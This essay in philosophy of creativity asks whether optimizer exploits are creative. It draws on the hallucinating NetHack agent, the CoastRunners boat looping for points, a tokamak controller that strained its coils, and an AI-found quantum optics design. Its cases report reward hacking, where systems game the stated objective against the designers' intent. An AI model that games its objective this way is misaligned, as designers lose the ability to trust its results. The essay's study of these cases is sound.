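# Whether an optimizer's exploit has creative value: the stated objective, the designer's intent and who judges

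## What an exploit is and what "value" means in definitions of creativity

Most psychologists define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the usual reason for requiring value, which is that a meaningless string of letters can be new and still deserve no praise. Kant made much the same point in 1790, writing that "there can be original nonsense".

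Computer programs that search for solutions make the second requirement hard to apply. A programmer writes a rule for scoring candidate solutions, and the program tries many of them. Occasionally it finds an exploit, which is a solution that nobody had thought of and that gets a top score but is useless to the programmer. An exploit may well be new. Whether it is valuable depends on whose standard counts, and on the usual definition it must be valuable to be creative. Some philosophers add that only an agent can create anything, which might disqualify the program. But that dispute is about the maker, so we can ask whether an exploit has value without settling it.

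### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game. The player descends through levels that are newly generated for each game, fights monsters, manages food and equipment, and must finally carry an amulet back up from the bottom. Researchers use the game to test reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring more of them. In one test, the Oracle task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Before 2023, nobody had reported real progress on this task without giving the agent demonstrations of human play.

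Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, got further by adding a second source of reward. NetHack prints short messages on the screen, such as "The door opens." The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model, and asked it which of the two it preferred, given what it knew of the game. They trained a reward function on the answers, and the agent then maximised a weighted sum of that reward and the task's own 50. It worked, apparently: the agent completed the Oracle task in about 30% of attempts. (The figure is 40% in a later retelling by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning systems that surprised their makers.)

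The researchers then found that the agent almost never left the first level. It stayed alive there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which makes a NetHack character hallucinate. While a character hallucinates, the game shows monsters with false, changing appearances. The agent would find another monster and refrain from attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster would eventually appear as the Oracle. The environment counted the task as complete because it checks whether a nearby character appears to be the Oracle.

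Whether the agent achieved its objective depends on what "objective" means, and people use the word for at least three things that they rarely need to distinguish. The first is the signal in the code, which gives 50 points when something that looks like the Oracle is close by. The second is the task as anyone would describe it in words, which is to go deep into the dungeon and find the Oracle. The third is the purpose behind the task. According to Dharna and colleagues, the Motif researchers thought that reaching the Oracle would be a good proxy for learning to play NetHack well, because the journey demands combat, planning and long survival. The agent completely satisfied the signal but failed the task as described in words. It served the purpose badly, though perhaps not as badly as it first seems, since lasting thousands of turns and picking out one useful corpse among hundreds of kinds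 of monster takes some competence at the game.

An agent can also satisfy both the wording of a task and its code without serving the purpose of the score. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 NetHack competition that ranked agents by game score. Many of the high scorers stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, making no progress toward the amulet.

It is clearest to use *objective* only for the signal in the code, because the program receives that signal but not the task in words or the purpose. The task in words and the purpose are both part of the *designer's intent*, which is what the people who wrote the objective wanted it to bring about. This includes limits they never wrote down, such as the requirement that the Oracle be real.

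### Score and worth

An optimizer is any procedure that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure. Examples include reinforcement learning and artificial evolution, which copies and mutates the best-scoring candidates over many generations. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, gave a definition that covers what happened to the Oracle task and that many researchers have since adopted. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In the article's main example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which is much easier than stacking. Specification gaming is also called "reward hacking", and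 the usual example is a boat in a racing game that circles for points and never finishes.

A solution x has a score f(x) on the objective and a worth g(x) by the designer's intent. An exploit is a solution with high f and low g that scores well because the two measures differ. In the Oracle task, a successful hallucination and an honest descent both get a task reward of 50, so they have the same f, but they clearly differ in g.

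For the Motif agent, f also includes the reward that came from the language model. An agent that trained on the task reward alone never found the hallucination trick. The language model's preferences led to fairly sensible play by themselves, but through them the agent learned the skills it needed to reach the loophole. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". Two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour when an agent optimizes them separately can lead to an exploit when it optimizes their sum. When the researchers reworded the instructions to the language model, keeping the meaning almost the same, the new agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The exploit therefore depended partly on an accident of phrasing, which is a reason not to credit the agent with too much ingenuity. The Motif method still did well, though with a lower success rate,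 in a version of the task where success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) used the two-function picture to give the first formal definition of reward hacking, although they credit work from 2017 with an equivalent distinction between corrupted and uncorrupted rewards. A policy π is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are its expected total rewards under two reward functions. The pair of functions is *hackable* if the two rank some policies π and π′ in opposite orders, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

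Suppose an honest agent reached the real Oracle in one attempt out of ten. The task reward would rank it below the hallucinating agent, which succeeds in three out of ten, but the designer's intent would rank it above. That reversal is all the definition requires. The definition is also symmetric, so swapping f and g changes nothing, and a person has to decide which of the two is the "true" reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless one of them is constant or both put all policies in the same order. A written objective will therefore normally rank some policies differently from the designer's intent, although the theorem does not guarantee that a real optimizer will find those policies.

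### What "valuable" leaves blank

Researchers on computer creativity most often use the definition by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) describes a creative person as someone who can produce ideas or objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable". Psychologists more often cite Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger's 2012 article on the standard definition, which states that "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness" (quoted in Abraham, 2023, *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*). Kim and Runco report in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the 2012 article is still the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*.

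The hallucination trick does well on most of these criteria. Earlier algorithms had not found it in this environment, and it surprised people who knew the game and the software. The definitions are less helpful than they seem for deciding whether it was "valuable" or "effective". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "appropriate to the task at hand" among the phrases psychologists have used for this part of the definition. Eating the mold was appropriate to the task as written in the code but useless for the task as described in words.

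Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, argues that effectiveness is always relative to a norm, meaning some set of goals, criteria or values, and that in practice researchers take the norm from somebody's point of view. He compares Vincent van Gogh with Betty, a New Caledonian crow that made a kind of tool she had never made before or seen another crow make, and used it to get food. Betty's tool was effective for her own purposes. When people today call van Gogh creative, they judge his paintings against the history of art and the standards of present-day connoisseurs, and give little weight to his own opinion of them. Both can be called creative, but the norm differs between the two cases and so, in Colin's view, does the concept of creativity.

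So the word "valuable" is incomplete until someone has said to whom a thing is valuable, for what end, and by whose judgement. The Oracle case suggests that answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

The hallucinating agent has almost no value to anyone who wanted a program that plays NetHack, but it was useful to people who study exploits. Klissarov and colleagues named the phenomenon and suspect that it may also occur in chat agents. Dharna and colleagues take it as a practical warning that an environment may still have a loophole even if weaker algorithms fail to find one. This usefulness is real, but somebody can learn something from almost any failure, and it would be odd to call every instructive failure creative for that reason.

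The end matters separately from the beneficiary, because one beneficiary can have several ends. The same researchers wanted a high success rate on a hard benchmark and an agent that had learned the game, and the hallucination served only the first. Boden counts two meanings of "new" and three of "surprising", but says nobody could count the meanings of "valuable". Because values change, vary between cultures and are disputed within them, she thinks many arguments about creativity are really arguments about value. This seems right about exploits, since two people can agree on everything the NetHack agent did and still disagree about whether it was creative.

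Even when it is clear who a product should benefit and what it is for, someone or something has to decide whether it succeeds. In the Oracle task, a piece of code decided this by checking only appearances, and the researchers reached the opposite verdict when they inspected the agent's behaviour. Runco and Jaeger concede, in a passage that Colin quotes, that their definition does not settle "who is to judge each" criterion. In some theories the judges are experts in the domain, and their acceptance is part of what makes a thing creative. Abraham objects that psychologists rely too much on outside judges of any kind and forget the creator's own verdict. She counts a cocktail with anchovies in it as creative, on a personal scale, even if it is new and satisfying only to the person who mixed it. Her suggestion is hard to apply to an optimizer, because the nearest thing it has to a verdict of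 its own is f, and treating a score as the optimizer's verdict already assumes that it can have one.

### A good sign and a problem

People who build optimizers ran into the same ambiguity. Krakovna and colleagues look at specification gaming from two perspectives. A developer of learning algorithms wants a program that can achieve whatever objective it receives. Atari games and Lego blocks are only test problems for this developer, so it doesn't matter if the program uses a loophole. An exploit is "a good sign", because the program has found a new way to do exactly what the objective specifies. For someone who wants the blocks stacked, the same exploit is a problem. The fault lies in the design of the reward, since the algorithm optimized the reward it was given.

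The Oracle task fits this description well. The hallucination was an impressive result for a test of the Motif method, because it required a long chain of steps in a game full of ways to die, and an agent without the extra reward never managed it. But the task had failed as a way of teaching a program to play NetHack.

Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on a spectrum with Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move broke the conventions of expert play, and some players took it for an operator's mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. They put the block and the move at opposite ends of the spectrum and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". This seems too pessimistic for the two ends. AlphaGo was scored on winning, which was what its designers wanted, so Move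 37 had high f and high g. The designers of the Lego task, if asked, would have said at once that they had no use for an upside-down block. The claim is more convincing for cases in the middle, where the designers themselves may be unsure what they wanted. It also holds for the optimizer, because a high score alone is not enough to tell whether a solution is more like the move or the block.

Machine learning researchers mostly call both kinds of solution creative. Dharna and colleagues write of agents that discover "creative strategies" which do well on the modified objective, f, and poorly by the designer's actual criterion of success, g. By Boden's definition, these strategies are creative only if a high score on f is itself a kind of value. In that case, a hallucinated Oracle is as valuable as a real one. If g is the measure of value instead, no exploit can be creative, because low g is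 part of what makes something an exploit. Or the value might lie in something that neither f nor g measures, such as the use that other people later find for the result.

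## The racing boat that scored without racing: effective for which end

A high score on the objective might have value in the way any effective means does, because it gets something done. The racing boat that circles for points is a good test of this idea, because it was very effective and its designers had no use for the result.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, is the original account. They were training reinforcement learning agents on computer games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Most people who play it try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would still reflect how well a boat was racing, so they used it as the reward and put the game into an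 internal benchmark for racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movement so that it reached them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It never finished the race, but it scored more than a boat can score by completing the course in the normal way, and on average 20% more than human players. (The comparison flatters the agent a little. The people were presumably trying to race, so the 20% doesn't measure how much better the agent was at something that both were attempting.)

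Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a "shaping reward", which is a reward for steps on the way to a goal. This suggests that the agent neglected a larger reward for finishing. Clark and Amodei mention no such reward, only the game's own score. If there was none, the agent gave up nothing that its objective measured, because racing counted only as a way of reaching targets. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the track had had no lagoon or a slightly different arrangement of targets. The same scoring rule on another track might have produced behavior that looked like racing.

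### A new means to an old end

The philosopher Paisley Livingston argues in *Explicating 'creativity'* (2018) that creativity requires no value beyond effectiveness. On his account, a creative achievement is an original way of bringing about some end, whether good, bad or indifferent. He offers this as an explication, a precise meaning chosen for a vague word because that meaning is useful for inquiry.

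Livingston begins with novelty. Everything is new in some respect, but not every respect matters to creativity. Erich Segal's *Love Story* was the first best-selling romance by a classics professor at Yale, and that doesn't make the book creative. To find the respect that matters, Livingston compares three high jumpers. Valeriy Brumel used the familiar straddle technique to set the first of his six world records in 1961, when he became the first person to clear 2.23 metres. Richard Fosbury abandoned the straddle and turned his back to the bar just before taking off. With this "Fosbury flop" he won the Olympic gold medal in 1968 and set an Olympic record, though not a world record. Debbie Brill worked out a similar jump about two years after Fosbury, without knowing of his.

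Livingston calls Fosbury and Brill creative but not Brumel, even though Brumel had jumped higher than anyone before him. All three wanted to clear the highest bar they could within the rules, but only Brumel used an existing method. The novelty that matters is therefore in the means. Brill's case shows that a creative person needn't be the first to use a method, as long as she didn't get it from somebody else.

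A new means must also work. Livingston imagines someone who invents an elaborate chess opening that advances the rook and bishop pawns and loses to any moderately skilled opponent. He thinks it would be wrong to call the opening creative, because it doesn't serve the inventor's goal of an effective opening, even if the inventor believes it does. Partial success can be enough, however. Some early flying machines generated enough lift to leave the ground but then crashed because they lacked adequate steering. Livingston thinks people call such machines creative failures because part of the design did what the inventor wanted.

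Livingston's full condition applies to actions that an agent performs successfully by some means. Such an action is creative if and only if the agent is using that means for that kind of action for the first time, and the agent's intentional use of it doesn't depend on knowing that somebody else used it before. The condition doesn't require the action to be worth performing. Suppose a novice at chess sets out to lose, a silly goal that is fairly easy to reach against an opponent who wants to win. After some thought and experiment, the novice hits on the tactic of bringing the king out early. Livingston asks whether this is creative, answers "Well, why not?" and counts it as mildly creative. Anyone who disagrees could demand that a creative solution work better than the average solution in some relevant group, and the novice's tactic might not meet that standard.

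Both chess examples apply to the boat. As a way of winning a race, circling in a lagoon is like the hopeless opening. As a way of scoring points, it is like the novice's tactic, except that it was harder to find and did better than the people who played the game. It would pass even the stricter test if human players are the relevant group. It also seems to meet the requirement of originality, since the agent learned from the score and not from anyone's example. (Clark and Amodei suggest human demonstrations as one way of preventing the problem, because nearly everyone who played would try to complete the course.)

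On Livingston's account, the loop is effective for scoring but useless for winning. These judgements don't conflict, because the functions f and g measure success at different ends.

### Whether the end must be worth having

One might object that the points the boat scored in the lagoon are worthless, and that a good means to a worthless end is worthless too. This reasoning underlies what Livingston calls honorific definitions, in which "creative" is a term of praise that applies only to what serves a good end.

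Livingston's main counterexample comes from the psychologist Carl Rogers, who wrote in 1954 that a person who devises a subtler form of torture for political prisoners seemed to him as creative as one who discovers a way of relieving pain. Livingston imagines a sadist who invents a device that inflicts more pain than any before. He sees no reason why the device must also have some good use, as a defender of the honorific view might say, because an effective means to an evil end need not be an effective means to any good one. For readers who find the device too contrived, he points to the many inventive crimes on record, some of which ruined the criminals themselves.

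Livingston finds few arguments on the other side. In the boldest, the philosopher David Novitz claimed in 2003 that the concepts of creative and destructive acts exclude each other, and that deliberately harmful acts are destructive. Livingston replies that Novitz uses "destructive" in two senses. Nobody can create and destroy the same thing in the same sense at the same time, but the sadist creates a device and hurts a person, who may well survive. Destroying a bad thing can also be good, so destruction is not the same as wrongdoing.

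In an earlier paper, from 1999, Novitz had set a weaker condition, that creative acts be intended to be of real value to some people and potentially be so. Livingston's reply depends on what "real value" covers. If it covers the device's value to the sadist, the condition is too weak to make "creative" a term of honour. If it doesn't, the torture device is again a counterexample for anyone who agrees that the device is creative. Novitz did not agree, and reclassified such cases as "ingenious destructiveness", as Pearson (2020) reports in *The Value of Malevolent Creativity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this sort of denial ad hoc, and the denial does seem to rename the awkward cases without explaining why they differ from creativity.

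Another defence is that creativity is a virtue and that no one can have one virtue without the others, so a wicked act can't be creative. But whether creativity is a virtue is part of the dispute. Livingston points out that Aristotle, a main source for the idea that the virtues are inseparable, allowed villains to be clever, and sees no reason to treat creativity differently.

The Encyclopedia offers a better argument for the honorific view than these, comparing "creative" with "progress". People call a change progress only if they think it is good, and perhaps the same is true of calling a new thing creative. This argument depends only on how people use the word, not on any theory of destruction or virtue.

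Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to settle the case of the boat. An honorific definition separates good ends from bad ones, and winning a race in a computer game is not obviously a better end than collecting points in one. If the end has to be good in itself, a perfect race is as doubtful as the lagoon loop. If it is enough that somebody enjoys the game or learns from it, the loop might qualify too. The difference between the exploit and the solution that Clark and Amodei expected is that they wanted one end and not the other. Anyone who thinks the loop lacked value because it served the wrong end has to explain why the designers' end is the one that counts.

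Some critics think Livingston's view is too strict. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird describe an elaborate torture device that fails at its purpose because it kills its victims too quickly to make them suffer. They maintain that it could still be creative, and they go on to drop value from the definition altogether. Berys Gaut raises a similar problem about a terrorist plot that the police foil. The plot's creativity seems to lie in thinking it up, so its failure shouldn't matter. Livingston discusses partly successful aircraft but, as Pearson notes, not a plot that fails completely.

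Gaut's solution is that a creative thing must be good *of its kind*. A plan can be good as a terrorist plan even if nobody manages to carry it out. Hills and Bird answer that everything belongs to many kinds and is a better example of some than of others. This is a serious problem for judging the boat's loop, which was a terrible race but an excellent high-scoring run. They add that the most relevant kind is typically the one the creator intended. That works for Fosbury, who had the aim and found the method. It is harder to apply to CoastRunners, because the designers did not devise the loop and the program that found it may not have had any intentions.

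### The same loop at 0.855 and at zero

A formula from the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton makes it easy to see that creativity depends on an end. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2012), he starts from the office's requirement that an invention be new, useful and non-obvious, gives each quality a score between 0 and 1, and multiplies the three. Adding the scores instead would give a high total to an aeroplane made of cinder blocks, for its novelty, and to a reinvented wheel, for its usefulness.

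Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, writes the measure as

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the idea's initial probability, meaning how readily it comes up when work on the problem begins. The idea's final utility is u, and v is how much the creator knew about that utility before producing the idea. Originality is therefore 1 − p, and surprise is 1 − v. A perpetual motion machine has zero creativity on this measure, however ingenious it looks, because it can't work and u is 0. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) gives one way to calculate u, as the proportion of usefulness criteria that the final product meets. Where an idea simply succeeds or fails, u is 1 or 0.

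Suppose, for illustration, that the lagoon loop was an unlikely thing to try (p = 0.05) and that there was little reason beforehand to expect it to work (v = 0.1). If the end is to score points, u = 1 and the loop's creativity is 0.95 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.855. If the end is to win the race, the same behavior has u = 0 and its creativity is 0.95 × 0 × 0.9 = 0.

The loop scores zero by the designers' standard only because the three factors are multiplied, so the zero doesn't prove that the loop was uncreative by that standard. The plain average of the same factors is 0.95 when u is 1 and still about 0.62 when u is 0. Bhattacharjya makes the general point in *Preference Models for Creative Artifacts and Systems* (2016), using novelty and quality as the two attributes. If an additive rule gives novelty a weight of 0.7, an artefact with the highest novelty and the lowest quality scores 0.7, but under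 a multiplicative rule it scores zero. Bhattacharjya thinks the choice of rule should reflect the preferences of whoever is evaluating.

Anyone who multiplies the criteria for creativity assumes that a useless thing can't be creative at all. Simonton gives a reason for this, and the cinder-block aeroplane is a persuasive example. The reason is less persuasive for the boat's loop because, unlike the aeroplane, the loop does something well: it scores points.

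Even when the factors are multiplied, the loop scores zero only if u is exactly zero. If the designers gave the loop slight credit for the boat's timing and set u at 0.1, its creativity would be 0.0855. Simonton's measure is continuous, so a low u by the designers' standard makes an exploit less creative but not necessarily uncreative.

The calculation also simplifies by keeping v at 0.1 in both cases. Since v is knowledge of u, it should change when the end changes. Hardly anyone would have guessed that circling in a lagoon would outscore a completed race, but almost everyone could have predicted that it wouldn't win the race. With racing as the end, v is therefore close to 1, and the surprise disappears along with the utility. The product is already zero and stays there, but with v at 0.95 the average would fall from about 0.62 to 0.33.

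Simonton defines all three quantities by the creator's own experience while working on the problem, so the reader can't choose freely between the two values of u. He keeps this personal assessment separate from the later verdict of other people. Applying his definition to an optimizer raises the same difficulty as Abraham's appeal to the creator's own verdict, because the only candidate for the agent's own u is its score.

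The formula does help show when any creativity would have occurred. After training, circling is the agent's most probable behaviour and its payoff is well established, so p and v are both close to 1 and c is close to zero. Simonton treats this combination as expertise. Livingston's condition gives the same result, because it applies only to the first time an agent uses a means for a given kind of action. If the loop was creative, it was so when the agent discovered it during training, though a method that shifts behaviour gradually may not have a single moment of discovery.

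### Whether the objective has only borrowed value

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that scoring was ever a real end. Clark and Amodei cared about points only as a sign of good racing, and the agent didn't choose to care about them. Once the points stopped reflecting racing, nobody had a reason to want them, so collecting them efficiently had no value. On this argument, an objective gets all its value from the designer's intent, so it has none when an exploit satisfies it without serving that intent.

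The notion of "creative autonomy", from research on computer creativity, seems to support the argument. In *Developing Creativity*, Jennings (2008) addresses the suspicion that a creative program is only an elaborate tool for expressing its programmer's creativity. To escape that suspicion, a program needs creative autonomy, which has three requirements. The program must be able to evaluate its creations without asking for anyone else's opinion, and to change its standards without anyone directing when and how. Neither its evaluations nor its changes may be purely random.

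A program can meet the evaluation requirement with standards that a programmer gave it. On a generous reading, the boat might therefore pass, since using the game's score counter is arguably not asking for someone else's opinion. The score isn't random either. But the agent clearly fails the change requirement, because the same rule rewarded it throughout training and it had no way to develop a preference for finishing the race. In Jennings's terms it had no creative autonomy, and one might conclude that any value in its behaviour has to come from the people who supplied the standard.

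That conclusion doesn't follow. Jennings describes autonomy as the freedom to pursue a course independent of the programmer's intentions, and expects a program to gain it by changing its standards. The boat departed from its designers' intentions while keeping the standard they had supplied, because the score already differed from what they intended. The suspicion that a tool's output expresses its makers' creativity doesn't fit the boat well either, since Clark and Amodei had not thought of the loop and did not want it. Jennings also says that autonomy gives a system the potential to produce creative results but doesn't guarantee them. Autonomy concerns the circumstances in which something is made, so a system could lack it and still produce something effective.

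People also often pursue ends set by others, and they can still be creative in how they meet them. Fosbury accepted the high jump's goal and the way officials measured a jump, and his flop was a creative new way to clear the bar.

Livingston disagrees with Jennings, who holds that the difference between greater and lesser creativity lies in which problems one chooses to solve. When Gaut raised the related objection that a person can be creative in coming up with new ends, Livingston doubted that this is an achievement if the person finds no new means of realising them. The boat makes his answer plausible. If the agent had been able to revise its standard, had come to prefer finishing the race, and had then followed the course like everybody else, it would have been more autonomous, but there would have been less reason to call what it did creative.

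Unlike the agent, Fosbury presumably adopted his sport's end as his own, but a method can be effective without that. Livingston considers the suggestion that a creative act must at least seem valuable to the person who performs it, and offers the counterexample of a sadist who doesn't value his own cruelty but can't control his impulses and keeps finding clever new ways to satisfy them. The sadist's methods work even though nobody, including him, endorses their purpose. Similarly, a lock pick opens a lock even if everyone agrees that the lock should stay shut. The lagoon loop was effective for scoring, and it remained so after Clark and Amodei saw it and lost interest in the score.

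The problem with this reply is that if nobody has to endorse the end, almost any behaviour is an effective means to something. The loop, for example, was also an effective way to set a boat on fire. We need some way to choose the end by which to judge a means. A human inventor's means are usually judged by what the inventor was trying to do, and an optimizer's can be judged by its objective. Training reinforced the circling because it scored points, whereas the fires were a side effect that earned nothing. That is a reason to judge the loop by its score rather than its fires, whether or not anyone approves of scoring. But it doesn't justify ignoring the race, since the designers trained the agent in the hope that it would race.

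Livingston also requires the agent to use the means intentionally, and an optimizer may have no intentions. If it has none, the loop fails his definition of creativity for lack of an agent, but it would still have the kind of value he asks for.

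## The plasma controller and the ten-dimensional photon state: what counts as the designer's intent

The racing boat never finished its race, so its loop had little or no value on any reasonable account of its designers' intent. Intent is harder to apply when an optimizer does what its designers asked but in a way they didn't foresee. This happened in a fusion laboratory, where physicists asked their colleagues never to use the result again, and in a quantum optics group, which built years of research on its result.

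### Stable plasma from the wrong coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research. Its magnetic coils hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, inside the vessel. The plasma drifts and changes shape, so a control system has to keep adjusting the coil voltages. Engineers usually calculate the coil currents in advance and add several separate feedback controllers, each of which corrects one quantity, such as the plasma's vertical position. They have to redo much of this work for each new plasma shape.

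Researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne tried replacing the whole arrangement with one neural network. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes how they trained the network in a simulator and then ran it on a real tokamak without further tuning. The network set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. For each training run, they specified targets such as the plasma's position, current and shape. The software turned each error into a quality score between 0 and 1 and combined the scores into a single reward.

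The researchers also specified some limits. For example, a simulated run ended with a large penalty if the current in a coil went too high. Felici's (2022) slides for a talk about the project, *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list 18 components from which the team built its rewards. One penalizes voltages outside the permitted range, but none measures mechanical force on the coils.

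Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, explained in a 2023 podcast interview why that mattered. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which "put a lot of mechanical strain on the system" and which a human engineer would have known not to do. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again, because they feared it would eventually break the machine. The team retrained the controller without those coils, and it could still control the plasma.

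### Ten dimensions from two crystals

In March 2014 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student of the physicist Anton Zeilinger, began using a program to design experiments with entangled photons. Entangled photons have a joint quantum state that nobody can fully describe one photon at a time, and measurements on them are correlated. Krenn explains the "dimension" of the entanglement with colours. In two-dimensional entanglement, the photons in a pair turn out to be either both red or both green. A third dimension adds the possibility that both are blue.

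*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) introduced the program, Melvin, as a way around the limits of human intuition. Melvin assembled virtual experiments at random from components available in the laboratory, such as beam splitters and holographic plates, and calculated the quantum state each would produce. If all the photons were maximally entangled, it reported the result. It also added useful arrangements to its toolbox for later designs to build on.

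Krenn gave the program two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons with three-dimensional entanglement. Three possibilities for each pair make 3 × 3 = 9 joint possibilities, so Krenn thought nine dimensions was the maximum. When he came back a week later, the program had found a design with ten.

Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. The program's design relied on events in which one crystal produced all four photons and the other produced none. It also aligned the photons' paths so that they seemed to have passed through both crystals and nothing revealed which one had produced them. Quantum mechanics combines indistinguishable possibilities in a superposition, so the photons had no definite origin. Their origin therefore became another property that could contribute to their entanglement, which Krenn had not accounted for when he multiplied three by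 three.

It took Krenn and Zeilinger several days of discussion to work this out. The program had rediscovered a technique from a 1991 experiment by Leonard Mandel's group, which Krenn hadn't known about. According to Krenn, nobody had connected the technique with entanglement before. In *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016), Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues extended it to many other kinds of entangled state and acknowledged that they had found it by analysing a computer's output. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that none of the paper's authors had invented its central idea. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) reports using the technique in the laboratory. It also appears in computer-generated designs by Arlt, Krenn and Gu in *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025).

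### Four readings of intent

"What the designer intended" can mean the aim that the designer stated, the limits that went without saying, the method that the designer expected, or whatever the designer endorses after seeing the result. These usually coincide, so people rarely need to say which they mean. Here they come apart:

| Reading of intent | Plasma controller | Ten-dimensional state |
|---|---|---|
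| Stated aim | Met: the plasma stayed stable | Met: the entanglement was more complex |
| Unstated limits | Broken: the strategy strained the machine | Kept: the design used permitted components and sound physics |
| Expected method | Not followed | Not followed |
| Endorsement afterwards | Accepted as new, refused for further use | Welcomed |

Neither program followed the expected method, yet Krenn was delighted and the plasma physicists were alarmed. So departing from the expected method can't be enough to make a result worthless. The physicists refused the strategy because it strained the coils. If the coils had been strong enough, it's hard to see what the physicists would have objected to.

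The rest of the tokamak project supports this. When the researchers asked only for a particular position and current, one controller made the plasma less elongated, which removed its vertical instability. Controllers also drove the plasma current with a mix of two groups of coils, whose jobs conventional designs typically keep strictly separate. Degrave and colleagues present both behaviours as signs of what learned control might be able to do. This fits their general approach of specifying what the controller should achieve and leaving open how, which is why they recommend a "minimally specified" reward.

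Krenn's group also kept its objectives broad on purpose. In *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020) describe an experiment with 15 components and 120 choices for each, which allows about 10³¹ set-ups. A search for one exact quantum state is unlikely to succeed in a space that large, so they advise searching for a wide class of useful states. A designer who deliberately leaves the method open has little reason to object just because the optimizer finds an unexpected one.

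Sometimes, though, the designer does care about the method. In NetHack's Oracle task, the researchers cared about the journey, so an agent that reached the real Oracle through some harmless shortcut would still have disappointed them. The method was part of the aim, even if nobody said so. A rough test is whether the designer would still insist on the expected method after learning that another gives the same result with no added drawbacks. Krenn clearly wouldn't have. He describes nine dimensions as a limit that he "imposed", but nine was his prediction of what the available components could do. He had imposed only the supply of components, and the program stayed within it.

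The designer's intent can't be only the stated aim either. If the physicists had wanted only a stable plasma, the controller that strained the machine would have been as good as its replacement, and they would have had no reason to ask for a new one.

### Partial credit for the plasma controller

The boat failed at the race itself, so its designers had no success to weigh against the crashes and fires. The plasma controller succeeded at its task, but in a way that threatened damage. It seems to have had some value by the designers' intent, though less than they wanted, so the worth g(x) of a solution must come in degrees. But a single number for g(x) doesn't show why a solution falls short.

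Suppose that t measures how well a controller holds the plasma and m measures how well it spares the machine, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Give the controller that strained the coils t = 0.9 and m = 0.2. Now imagine a timid controller that puts almost no strain on the coils but usually loses the plasma, with t = 0.2 and m = 0.9. If g is the average of t and m, both controllers get 0.55. If g is the product, both get 0.18. (These numbers are invented, but any rule that treats t and m alike will produce the same tie.)

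Nobody in the laboratory would have treated the two controllers alike. The timid controller is safe but not worth running. The straining controller showed that a neural network could do a job the physicists had doubted it could do, and its strategy might be acceptable on a machine with stronger coils. We could separate the two by adding a veto that sets g to zero whenever m falls below 0.5. But then the straining controller would get the same zero as a boat that never finished its race, and its score would no longer reflect its success with the plasma.

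The team could have added a component for strain to the reward. Degrave and colleagues report that their method handles such additions well, and they used one to deal with a different hardware problem, coils whose current sticks near zero. For the straining controller, the team chose something closer to a veto and removed the coils altogether. But the physicists had also agreed that the strategy was new. They apparently thought it was worth knowing about but not worth using, a sensible opinion that can't be expressed in a single score.

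A single score also leaves out how often anyone plans to use the solution. The physicists feared that the machine would break "at some point", which suggests that the risk came mainly from repeated use. The strategy was worth a good deal for one demonstration but would have been worth very little as the everyday way to run a tokamak, where it might have wrecked the machine.

Counting how many of the designers' criteria a solution meets, one of Simonton's suggestions for measuring utility, doesn't help much because the score depends on how the criteria are divided. If the criteria are stability and low strain, the controller meets only the first and scores 0.5. *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tracey, 2023), another set of slides from the project, divides stabilising the plasma into controlling its radial position, its vertical position and its current.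 If each of these is a criterion alongside low strain, the same controller meets three out of four and scores 0.75.

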